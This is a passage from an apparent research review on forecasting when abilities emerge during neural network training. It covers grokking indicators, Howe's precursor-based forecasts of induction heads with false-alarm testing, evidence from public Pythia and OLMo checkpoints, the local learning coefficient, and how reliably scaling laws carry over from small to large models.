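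False alarms are a bigger weakness. For two other arithmetic operations, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, yet D rose to between 30 and 50 times its early level, well above the alarm rule's tenfold threshold. In the grokking runs D eventually rose at least 513-fold, so the two groups are easy to separate on a plot of the whole run, but they overlapped early on, when a warning would have been useful. Networks trained without weight decay on the operations that normally lead to grokking showed a comparable rise and didn't generalise either. Xu concludes that D can show that the loss surface is reorganising but can't predict whether grokking will follow.

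The follow-up reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means only that the controls did not grok. The alarm may still have gone off in them.

A second indicator gave advance warning of grokking in two tasks but not in a third, so results from a couple of tasks may not generalise. Xu measured how much of the weights' movement since the start of training lay along a single direction. In modular arithmetic and Dyck, this concentration began to fall before grokking. In one Dyck run it peaked at step 600, 2,300 steps before the network grokked. In SCAN it kept rising during and after grokking.

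Even the commutator defect, which passed on all three tasks, may not play the same role in each. Xu found that suppressing the gradient directions in which the defect was concentrated delayed or prevented grokking in every task. Pushing the weights to enlarge the defect had no effect in arithmetic but halved the time to grokking in Dyck. In SCAN, a mild push sped grokking up by about a third, while a strong one prevented it within the training budget. The same order of events may therefore have had different causes in different tasks, which makes it harder to predict what would happen in a fourth.

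### Other grokking indicators of 2026

Several other papers from 2026 propose indicators that don't require knowing what algorithm the network is learning. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly the variation in a network's internal representations is spread over different directions. If p_k is the share of the variation along direction k, and there are d directions, their measure is

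H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d

H equals 1 when the variation is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies along one direction. In all ten runs on modular arithmetic, H fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. The researchers put the 95% confidence interval for this success rate at 69% to 100%, but they appear to have derived the threshold from these same runs. For a task with permutations, the threshold was 0.655. In simpler networks without attention, H collapsed but the networks never grokked.

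Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, returned to the exponent that describes how far a disturbance spreads through the gradient. In modular addition, runs that would grok differed from the others 100 to 200 epochs before the transition, which is promising. But the exponent fell through 1 in modular addition and rose through 1 in XOR, so an observer would need to know the kind of task to know which direction to watch for. The crossing in modular addition also became visible only after Wang lined up the runs by the epoch at which each had grokked, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

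*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) proposes measurements for which computing time is less of an obstacle. They compare the attention patterns of different heads, which the network computes anyway, and add about 3% to training time. The average similarity between heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking. Verma's largest network has 85 million weights, far more than any of Xu's, but it was also learning modular arithmetic, and Verma explicitly makes no claims about language models. In a longer experiment, 4 of 20 networks failed to retain their accuracy after 20,000 epochs, so an indicator can correctly signal an ability that the network later loses.

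*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports its indicator's false alarm rate along with its lead time, which not all of these papers do. It tested the indicator on fresh runs, 5 that grokked and 12 that didn't. A lower threshold gave earlier alarms but more false ones. By contrast, Hennick and Corlouer looked for spectral warnings in four settings but reported neither lead times nor false alarm rates, according to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026).

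### Howe's grokking benchmark

Howe treats an indicator as a forecast that can fail. A forecasting rule may raise at most one alarm per run, and an alarm raised after the ability appears doesn't count as a success. Howe chooses the rule's threshold on training runs and allows false alarms in at most 5% of runs where the ability never appears. Any split between training and test data must leave at least five runs without the ability on each side.

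The first half of the study applies these rules to 466 existing grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and others on handwritten digits. In many of them, Howe had altered training to speed up, delay or block generalisation. A companion paper, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), describes some of these alterations, in which Howe added a training signal that pushed the network to represent certain pairs of numbers similarly. The network generalised in 22 of 30 runs when the grouped pairs had the same sum, which it was being trained to compute. It also generalised in 14 of 15 runs when the pairs had the same difference, probably because subtraction relies on the same periodic features, but in none of 20 when the groups were random. Runs like these are a good test because an indicator may respond to the alteration rather than to what matters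 for the ability.

Forecasting worked well when the training method stayed the same. On runs it had not been fitted to, a rule that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, with no false alarms on the structurally blocked runs. In a prospective test on new runs, the median lead was 18,000 steps.

Howe then fitted rules to ordinary runs and tested them on altered ones, and the combined rule's lead time collapsed. The alterations had disrupted the measurements that kept false alarms down. A simpler probe of the network's representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms on runs that resembled successful ones.

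The total size of the weights is one indicator that depends on the training method. Nanda and colleagues saw it fall smoothly for thousands of epochs before the test loss dropped. *ILDR* (2026) argues that weight size typically shifts at or after the transition, too late to be of much use. Howe found that it forecast grokking in ordinary runs, but its median lead time dropped to zero in altered runs that held the weights at sizes where ordinary runs never generalise. Frontier developers often change their training methods, so an indicator validated on one generation of models could fail in the same way on the next.

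Howe improved the warnings by using knowledge of the mechanism, combining the representation probe with a range of weight sizes in which, according to earlier work, generalisation is possible. This rule still gave a lead of 12,400 steps on the altered runs and missed none of them. Thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and handwritten digits in either direction.

Two further failures matter to the search for a general indicator. On the arithmetic runs, no rule met the 5% limit on false alarms, because blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs showed before generalising. In the initial validation, a spectral probe that needed no labelled answers had a lead of 34,200 steps, which looked like one of the best results in the field. When Howe repeated the test on new runs, the probe raised false alarms on blocked ones. It had mostly been detecting the alteration to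 the training method.

### Forecasting induction heads

For the second half, Howe trained small transformers on artificial languages and forecast when each would develop induction. The indicator was how strongly the network attended to the previous token, a precursor of induction. The alarm went off when this attention score reached 0.10. Howe counted induction as present when the network's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats (roughly seven times the probability on the right token) on two consecutive tests.

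The main experiment used 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices). They developed induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before induction in every network, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training steps it took to develop induction. The rank correlation between the timing of the alarm and of induction was 0.977, so the networks developed induction in almost exactly the order in which their precursors formed.

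Howe also tested the training loss as an indicator, using hindsight to choose the threshold most favorable to it. It ranked the networks equally well, with a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in one case it was 25 steps late. The correlation alone would make the two indicators look equally good, although the loss rule did little more than detect the transition as it happened.

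A forecast also has to be more accurate than a guess based on the other runs. All 30 networks developed induction within a 1,750-step window, so the timing in the other networks would have been enough to predict a new one to within about 900 steps, without measuring anything. Howe used 15 networks to calibrate a forecast that induction would develop 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This 300-step interval contained the true time in all 15 remaining networks, so the precursor did provide information about individual runs.

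Another 15 runs were capability-blocked. Ten networks were trained on a version of the language without repetition, so nothing in training rewarded induction, and five had only one layer. None of the 15 runs set off an alarm. Howe had expected the precursor to form in the networks trained without repetition and cause false alarms. It didn't form because each token in this language depended only on the one before it, so the network could predict the next token from the current one alone.

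Howe then fixed the rule in a public code repository before training two more sets of networks. Networks in the first set were wider and were trained with less repetition, and those in the second learned a new language. The forecast interval was correct for 10 of 10 networks in the first set and 9 of 10 in the second, and none of the six blocked runs in these sets raised an alarm. These are real prospective tests, although the advance record is in Howe's own repository and not with a third party.

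### A language that causes false alarms

The blocked runs had been an easy test because the precursor was useful in them only for supporting induction. Howe therefore designed a language in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one. Attending to the previous token now helped a network even if the text never repeated, so previous-token heads could form where induction heads could not.

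The original rule raised a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. The measurement was correct, since the previous-token heads had formed. In the earlier languages, these heads could form only where induction could too.

Howe fixed the rule by also requiring an early, gradual improvement in the network's handling of repeated text, measured at the same time as the precursor. This behavioural signal was no better alone. It misfired in 2 of 10 runs in the new language, and in the main experiment it had no correlation with when induction appeared. Together, the two signals produced no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. They also gave a longer median lead of 1,900 steps and put all ten successful networks in the correct order. Howe had chosen the combination before running the test, so it wasn't fitted to the failure.

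The combined signal is still demanding to use, because part of it is a behavioural test of the ability it is meant to predict, so a developer has to know what the early, weak form of that ability looks like. This is simple for copying repeated text, but the first weak signs of a capability such as planning a cyberattack might be hard to tell from ordinary competence at programming. Previous-token heads also show that a useful component can form for unrelated reasons. Many components of a dangerous capability would presumably be useful for harmless tasks, so false alarms of this kind may be the norm in frontier models. Howe's first language, in which the precursor had almost no other use, would then be the exception.

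### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The original forecast used a fixed delay of about 975 steps between the alarm and the arrival of induction. Howe tested this by changing the learning rate and the batch size. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. The fixed delay had passed the first two blind tests because neither changed the speed of learning much.

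Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant proportion of the time to the ability. The median was 84%, with a range from 74% to 90%, although the runs differed up to threefold in how long they took. This gives the rule

arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

Howe then fixed a forecast interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on five new networks with a different learning rate.

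| Test | What changed | Forecast | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Random seed only | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| Blind test 1 | Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| Blind test 2 | New language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Blind test 3 | New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

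The last result is a weaker test than the others because the forecast interval is wider. For an alarm at step 5,400, it covers about 1,350 steps, more than four times the width of the earlier intervals. The central prediction was still accurate. The ability appeared at between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm step, so a forecast of exactly 1.19 times would have been off by only about 3%.

If the same proportion held in a large training run in which an ability appeared on day 60, the alarm would sound on about day 51, leaving enough time to prepare an evaluation. But nobody knows why the proportion is 84%. Howe hypothesizes that different things the network could learn compete for the gradient. Without an explanation, there is no way to tell whether the figure applies only to induction heads, or also to two-layer transformers or learning in general.

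### How far these results carry

Xu's and Howe's papers are single-author preprints that had not been peer reviewed when they appeared. The experiments are also tiny. Xu estimates that the SCAN and Dyck work takes about 24 hours on one Apple computer, and Howe used one gaming graphics card. Other groups could repeat either study cheaply, and an independent repetition of Howe's blind tests would be more useful than testing another indicator on modular addition. Until then, the exact figures are provisional. The failures are easier to believe, partly because Howe had an obvious interest in not finding them.

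The results do support some transfer. Howe's precursor rule gave useful warning after changes to the network's width, the language and, once Howe had replaced the fixed delay with a proportion, the learning rate. We would expect this from theory when the mechanism stays the same. The precursor also came before induction in public checkpoints of larger models. The methods should carry over even if the thresholds do not, because a developer at any scale can fix a rule in advance, report lead time alongside false alarms, and test the rule on runs where the ability cannot form.

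The commutator defect has been tested on a wider range of tasks, but the results support a weaker conclusion. It can change before several kinds of grokking, and it also changes when no grokking follows. A change could therefore give a developer reason to examine a training run more closely, but it wouldn't identify which ability to look for.

Howe states that the study does not establish that such forecasts would work on frontier models, and lists what is missing. The biggest gap is knowledge of precursors. Researchers knew what comes before induction because they had already worked out the mechanism, which they have not done for most capabilities of concern. Howe's benchmark can score a proposed precursor, but researchers must first identify one to test.

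Frontier developers also lack blocked runs. Howe recommends building a library of them, by removing the training signal that an ability needs or choosing an architecture that can't support it, and considers this possible in principle at any scale. Blocking induction is straightforward because removing repetition is enough. To block assistance with weapons development, a developer would have to know which parts of a very large training set contribute to it, and removing them might also weaken many harmless abilities. The blocked model would then differ from the real one in so many ways that the absence of an alarm would mean little. Howe's own evidence is also limited, since no false alarms in 33 blocked runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

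Changes in training methods are a further problem. Howe's rule passed three blind tests, but each changed only one or two settings. A new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in data, architecture, optimiser and post-training at once. Howe advises retesting an indicator after any change that could affect how quickly abilities emerge, which for a frontier developer could mean every new model. Abilities can also fade during training, and a sudden gain may result from the scoring method. Howe believes that absolute criteria and forecast intervals can handle both problems, but has shown this only for induction.

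Howe offers a procedure that laboratories could start using now. They would find the precursor, combine it with a behavioural signal, test the combination on blocked runs, and calibrate the multiplier on runs with different seeds. The last step is the hardest for frontier developers, who usually have one run of each model. They would have to take the multiplier from smaller models and assume that it stays the same as models grow. Howe's experiments do not establish whether it does.

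## What saved checkpoints of larger language models show

Howe's toy networks had two layers and learned artificial languages. Researchers can test the same indicator on larger models without training any, because the developers of several open models have published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Researchers can measure a precursor and the ability it supports at each checkpoint, and see which appeared first.

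### Previous-token heads in three model families

Howe measured five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights, and OLMo and OLMo-2, two generations of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. None had more than about a billion weights. As in the toy experiments, Howe set the alarm level for attention to the previous token at 0.10 and counted a model as having induction if it had an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text.

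| Family | Last checkpoint without induction | Precursor score there | Advantage on repeated text there | First checkpoint with induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion tokens |

The previous-token head formed before induction in all five Pythia models and both OLMo models. Howe fixed the rules before measuring the OLMo models, which differ from Pythia in architecture, data and tokens. This precursor also gave an earlier alarm than the training loss in four of the five Pythia models, even though Howe chose the best loss threshold in hindsight.

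Induction did not always last. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score (how strongly the best head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence) reached 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens.

An experiment by Olsson and colleagues supports the idea that induction depends on the precursor, which the order of events alone doesn't prove. They altered the attention calculation so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then gained an in-context learning ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. The evidence is less clear in large models. Olsson and colleagues suggest that other heads that build on earlier heads may form at the same time, and that above some size these could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.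 In that case, a warning based on previous-token heads might precede a group of skills when researchers had thought to test for only one of them.

### What happens between two checkpoints

The token counts in the table are those of saved checkpoints, so they give only a range within which induction formed. Pythia's developers saved the weights at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens, so the two Pythia checkpoints in the table are steps 512 and 1,000. Howe found that all five Pythia models gained induction at the same token count, but one model could have needed nearly twice as many tokens as another without the difference showing up in these checkpoints.

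Widely spaced checkpoints also hide how abrupt a change was. In Pythia, the induction score rose from 0.019 at step 512 to 0.93 at step 1,000. It could have jumped within 20 steps or climbed steadily for nearly 500. If another quantity had risen and fallen between those steps, the checkpoints would not show it.

Lead time is the hardest thing to recover from saved checkpoints. If the precursor crossed the alarm level between steps 256 and 512, and induction arrived between steps 512 and 1,000, then the alarm came anywhere from 26% to 100% of the way to induction. The Pythia checkpoints therefore can neither confirm nor rule out the median of 84% found in Howe's toy networks. For OLMo-2, the apparent lead of 20 billion tokens could be almost entirely due to the gap between checkpoints.

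Howe's observation of the intermediate state is slightly surprising, because if the alarm comes at 84% of the time to the ability and each checkpoint is at twice the step of the one before, a checkpoint will fall between the two events only about a quarter of the time. For the 84% figure to hold in the other families, induction must have arrived before about 9.5 billion tokens in OLMo and 1.2 billion in OLMo-2. Observing the intermediate state may have been luck, or previous-token heads may form relatively earlier in these models. If they do form earlier, developers would get more warning but couldn't use the toy multiplier of 1.19 to predict when the ability will arrive.

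More frequent checkpoints would settle this. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five models of 124 million weights from different random seeds and saved 222 checkpoints of each, at steadily wider intervals. Barez and colleagues report that the loss on individual tokens rose or fell suddenly in these runs, at points that were consistent across runs. Few published models have checkpoints this frequent in early training, when induction heads form.

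### Predicting the timing from the training settings

A developer may not need to look inside the network to know roughly when induction will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million weights on web text and also analysed Pythia models with up to 7 billion. They predicted when the induction score would start to rise from two settings that the developer chooses before training:

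steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form in 23% fewer steps, but after 55% more tokens. Model size did not significantly affect when they formed. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, apparently on the same runs used to estimate the exponents.

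This correlation makes the equation look more precise than it is. Its predictions range from about 12 million to 800 million tokens, and over a range that wide, an equation can correlate very well with the results and still make sizeable errors on individual runs. For Pythia it predicts about 390 steps, but Howe found almost no induction at step 512, so the prediction is too early by at least a fifth or so. Aoyama and colleagues also describe their models as covering more than three orders of magnitude in size, although the largest, at 7 billion parameters, is only 140 times the size of the smallest, at 50 million.

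OLMo is a bigger problem for the equation. Each of its training steps used about 4 million tokens, so the equation predicts a transition at roughly 1 to 1.5 billion tokens for any common sequence length. Aoyama and colleagues therefore assumed that OLMo's first public checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the transition. Howe put the transition between 8 and 12 billion tokens. Part of the gap arises because Howe defined the transition by a later event, the point at which the model became good at predicting repeated text. But the gap is at least fivefold, so it probably has other causes too. One may be the learning rate, which strongly affected timing in Howe's toy runs but isn't in the equation.

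If the settings largely determine when induction forms, a precursor is useful only if it predicts the timing in individual runs better than the settings do. Howe could test this with 30 toy networks that shared their settings, but the public suites contain only one run per configuration. One run gives one alarm time and one arrival time, which isn't enough to tell whether the two vary together.

Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads did not form in models trained on ordinary web text in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer. In another 60 models, trained on artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics, whether they formed depended on how often a token recurred within a sequence and how reliably the same token followed it. Researchers could use these findings to build capability-blocked runs that are closer to real pre-training than those using Howe's artificial languages.

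### Fifty runs with different seeds

*PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, added 45 runs to the original Pythia suite, giving each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, ten runs with the same settings but different random seeds. The runs generally developed in similar ways. Accuracy on the easier benchmarks began to rise at around step 1,000 regardless of size or seed, and only two of the fifty runs finished with unusual accuracy for their size.

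Researchers still can't use these runs to test a forecast of induction, because the runs follow the original checkpoint schedule. If induction forms in the gap between steps 512 and 1,000 in all ten runs, a researcher won't know which run changed first. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge that early changes may be too consistent across seeds to show how they relate to the formation of circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task). They suggest that researchers may have to intervene in training to find out.

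The two unusual runs, both with 410 million weights, do provide a test of a different warning sign. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, then fitted a model that used them to assign the checkpoint to one of five hidden states. The two runs departed from the normal sequence of states long before their benchmark scores collapsed. A state model fitted to networks with only 31 million weights was enough to distinguish them, and the time spent in each of its states explained 97% of the variation in final accuracy among the ten large runs. When the state model was fitted to the 14-million-weight networks, the time spent in each state explained only 18%.

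This internal measurement did carry over from small models to larger ones, but a developer could not have used it as an early warning, because reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The 97% also depends heavily on the two failed runs. Among the 160-million-weight models, where no run failed, the same approach explained 3%. The measurement also identified runs that were going wrong, which is a different task from predicting a new ability.

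Larger sets of runs are rare. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each. The group analysed 21 checkpoints per run but did not release them. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, they came at intervals of about 10 billion tokens, which is too far apart to time an event that usually happens within the first few billion tokens.

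*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models first base their predictions on how common each word is and later rely more on longer word sequences. This order was the same across the models studied, but the shift was weaker in smaller ones. A threshold chosen on a small model could therefore trigger an alarm at the wrong time in a large one, even though both go through the same phases.

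### Delayed generalisation in ordinary pre-training

Grokking, another transition seen in toy models, is harder to look for in language models than induction is. Pre-training has no withheld test set like the ones in grokking experiments, so researchers have to construct a substitute.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested the models on grammar. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one of them ungrammatical, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". An item counted as exposed if its key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text. The models reached 80% accuracy on exposed items first. On five kinds of grammar, the 60-million-weight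 models took another 100 to 900 steps to reach the same accuracy on unexposed items.

Muckatira and colleagues compared the delay with 1,000 random divisions of the items into groups of the same sizes, to check that it wasn't due to chance. However, phrases that appear in a sample of web text probably contain more common words than phrases that don't, so a model might learn them sooner even without having seen the exact phrase. The random divisions don't rule out this simpler explanation. The selection of tests was also narrow, since only six of 67 sets of sentence pairs met the criteria, partly because the models learned many of the others too early or not well enough. One of the six showed no delay.

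Internal changes gave little warning that these networks were about to generalise. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, Muckatira and colleagues took the difference between the model's internal representations of the two. They then measured how many independent directions these differences covered. This number fluctuated during the delay and rose clearly only after the model had generalised.

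The largest model in which researchers have looked for grokking is OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints from its single training run. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low. Before testing each checkpoint, they lightly fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Benchmark scores in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry improved after the model had memorised related passages, and the timing of both memorisation and improvement differed between groups of data.

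Some of the sharpness comes from how Li and colleagues grouped the test questions. Each group contained the questions that the model answered correctly every time from a given checkpoint onward, so the group's accuracy had to rise by that checkpoint. Muckatira and colleagues object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pre-training alone produced the pattern.

Li and colleagues also propose an indicator based on how much the routes that different inputs take through the experts differ. These routes became more similar as the model generalised, and the average difference between them had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy. Training loss correlated much less strongly with accuracy. But they calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the indicator followed a gain already under way. Several of the rank correlations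 they report (0.949, 0.975 and 0.986) are what four, five and six points would give if they were in perfect order apart from one tie. Each result may therefore depend on about half a dozen checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly over so few. The indicator hasn't given advance warning of anything, though it could still save a developer the cost of repeated benchmark tests.

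### The local learning coefficient

All the indicators so far require researchers to choose a skill or a component to watch, or, for OLMoE, a particular architecture. The local learning coefficient requires none of these. It measures how quickly the set of good solutions around a trained network shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the network's own loss. For small ε, leaving out a slowly varying factor,

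V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is lowest when both are zero. If the excess loss is x² + y², the settings whose excess loss is below ε form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is x² + y⁴, the surface is flatter along y and λ is 3/4. If it is just x², y has no effect and λ is 1/2. If ε shrinks 100-fold, the area shrinks 100-fold in the first case, about 32-fold in the second and 10-fold in the third. A lower λ means the weights can vary in more ways without the network losing accuracy, so researchers treat λ as a measure of how complex the network's solution is. In a real network, they estimate λ by letting the weights drift randomly near their current values and recording how much the loss rises.

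In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient as a small language model trained, and divided the training into five stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* lists what happened in each. The model learned common pairs of tokens in the first stage and longer patterns in the second. Previous-token heads began to form in the third and induction heads in the fourth. The researchers could not determine the main change in the fifth.

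As that unexplained stage shows, the coefficient can reveal a change nobody knew to look for, but a developer who saw such a change couldn't tell whether the model had gained a dangerous skill, a harmless one or no new skill. Barez and colleagues describe a refined version that measures one attention head at a time and led researchers to a previously unknown circuit. This version takes a lot of computation, and so far researchers have used it only on toy models.

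The coefficient is also difficult to use during training because its definition assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, and a half-trained network usually isn't. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to events they identified after training. Nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

### Known circuits and hindsight

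Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of nearly all early-warning evidence. Howe's OLMo tests partly address it, because the rules were set before the measurements were made. But those tests used a precursor that Olsson and colleagues had identified years earlier by examining the internals of fully trained models.

There is some evidence of internal precursors for abilities other than induction. In one study described by Barez and colleagues, models that fill in missing words developed attention patterns that follow sentence structure before they improved on a grammar test. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, before it rose quickly. Together with Howe's results, these studies make it reasonable to expect detectable precursors for some abilities in larger models.

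However, these are all simple, harmless skills, and researchers already had a good idea of which mechanism to measure. The evidence is also much stronger on the order of events than on how much warning the indicators give. Barez and colleagues urge caution about carrying numbers over from grokking. The problems with thresholds, timing equations and multipliers in Pythia and OLMo suggest that the same caution applies to induction, although the evidence on induction is much better.

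Monitoring one mechanism through a long training run is also difficult because networks keep reorganising after they learn a skill. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained on one checkpoint works less well on others, that the components behind an ability can change while the ability persists, and that some induction heads later change function. A developer would have to keep checking that the indicator still measured the same thing.

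The public checkpoints provide no false alarm rate, because every model in Howe's sample eventually gained induction. Barez and colleagues describe a project that could help provide one for a more worrying subject. It trained three models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with different data filters, and showed that filtering could keep out knowledge used as a stand-in for biological hazards. If someone proposed a precursor for that knowledge, researchers could check whether the precursor still appears in the filtered models.

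## Predicting large models from small ones

Researchers have used public checkpoints to look for known circuits in larger models. A stricter test of whether findings from small models hold in larger ones is to fit a formula to small models, use it to predict a number for a larger model, and then measure that number. Researchers have done this repeatedly for loss and for scores on particular tasks. Neither is an internal indicator, but researchers have worked on predicting both for years, so the results give a fair idea of how accurate such predictions can be.

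### The scaling law for loss

Loss is the easier of the two to predict. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common formula:

L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters (weights) and d is the number of tokens in the training data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited data. Both shrink towards zero as p and d grow. The remaining term, ε, is the irreducible error, which exists because nobody could predict every word of a text from the words before it. Researchers estimate ε and the other constants by fitting the formula to models they have trained.

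Training takes about 6pd arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. The best choice is the point where a 1% increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount:

ιζ/p^ι = κη/d^κ

If a developer keeps to this balance, the excess loss L − ε is proportional to c^(−ικ/(ι+κ)), where c is compute. For example, if ι and κ were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15, and halving the excess loss would take about 100 times as much compute.

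Loss suits extrapolation from small models because it averages over an enormous number of predictions, so sudden gains on rare skills barely affect it, as in Michaud and colleagues' model.

### Why task scores are harder to predict

A developer can't tell which skills a model will have from an accurate forecast of its loss, so they would also want to predict its performance on tasks. A task score is based on far fewer data points than the loss, and each answer usually counts as either right or wrong. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, raising its reliability on each step from 50% to 90% raises its score on the whole problem from 0.1% to 35%, and most of that rise comes after reliability passes 80%.

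Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't seem to explain all the sudden gains that people see as models grow, though some researchers have argued that it does. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and still found abrupt gains on two standard benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and CommonsenseQA.

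Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion weights. They then used smaller models to predict how a model with 13 billion weights would score on 30 tasks. The prediction errors were larger on tasks where the big model's score fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.65, so noise accounts for a little under half of the variation in error. Noise also makes lead times less reliable, because a score that fluctuates by a point or two will cross any fixed threshold at a somewhat arbitrary checkpoint.

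Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often task scores follow a simple trend at all. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had reported that performance scales reliably, and checked whether each score y followed

y = a·exp(cL) + b

where L is the loss on held-out text. Only 18 tasks did, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to predict, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. These were ordinary benchmarks in wide use.

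The 39% could be quite different for another collection of tasks, and sorting curves into categories takes some judgement. A second comparison is more troubling. Lourie and colleagues looked at ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and some tasks behaved differently for the two groups. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores changed direction as the loss fell, while the other's followed a clean trend. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's scores appeared to have no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left another task out of their analysis because one version of the testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct.

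An irregular curve may come from the model, the test or the range of models. A new test for a hazard has no record of how its scores change with scale, so its developer shouldn't assume that it belongs to the minority of tests whose scores are predictable. But Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might make task scores more predictable, as happened with training, which was once notoriously unreliable.

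### Badly tuned small models

Lourie and colleagues (2026) give a reason for some of the failures at small scale. Researchers usually try only a few combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the batch size. In their main experiment, Lourie and colleagues tried more than 3,800 combinations, choosing the values of seven hyperparameters at random for each run, in models with about 4 million to 268 million weights. They fitted the scaling law for loss to models with up to 34 million weights and tested it on the largest models.

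When the search tried only 4 combinations at each model size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but its predictions were imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger models accurately. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error on the largest models by 98%, but the law was recognisable without this change.

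Small models need a wider search over settings because good combinations are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million weights. Four random tries would therefore include at least one combination this good 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% of the time at the larger. A researcher who tried only four would usually make the smallest models look worse than they are, by an amount that depends on luck, and a curve fitted to those results would include that error.

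A failed transfer may therefore reflect a badly tuned small model rather than a real difference between small and large ones. Indicators could easily fail to transfer for this reason. If an alarm comes late in a toy network and early in a larger one, the toy network may have had a poor learning rate, since learning rate strongly affected timing in Howe's experiments. Toy studies rarely search as widely as Lourie and colleagues did. Xu's arithmetic runs, for example, covered six learning rates.

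Researchers can check whether they have tuned enough without using the larger model, before they see whether their prediction came true. Near the best settings, the losses from a random search follow a known distribution, which Lourie and colleagues call the noisy quadratic. If that distribution doesn't appear, the search has probably missed the best settings. Checking this in advance makes it harder to blame bad tuning whenever a prediction fails.

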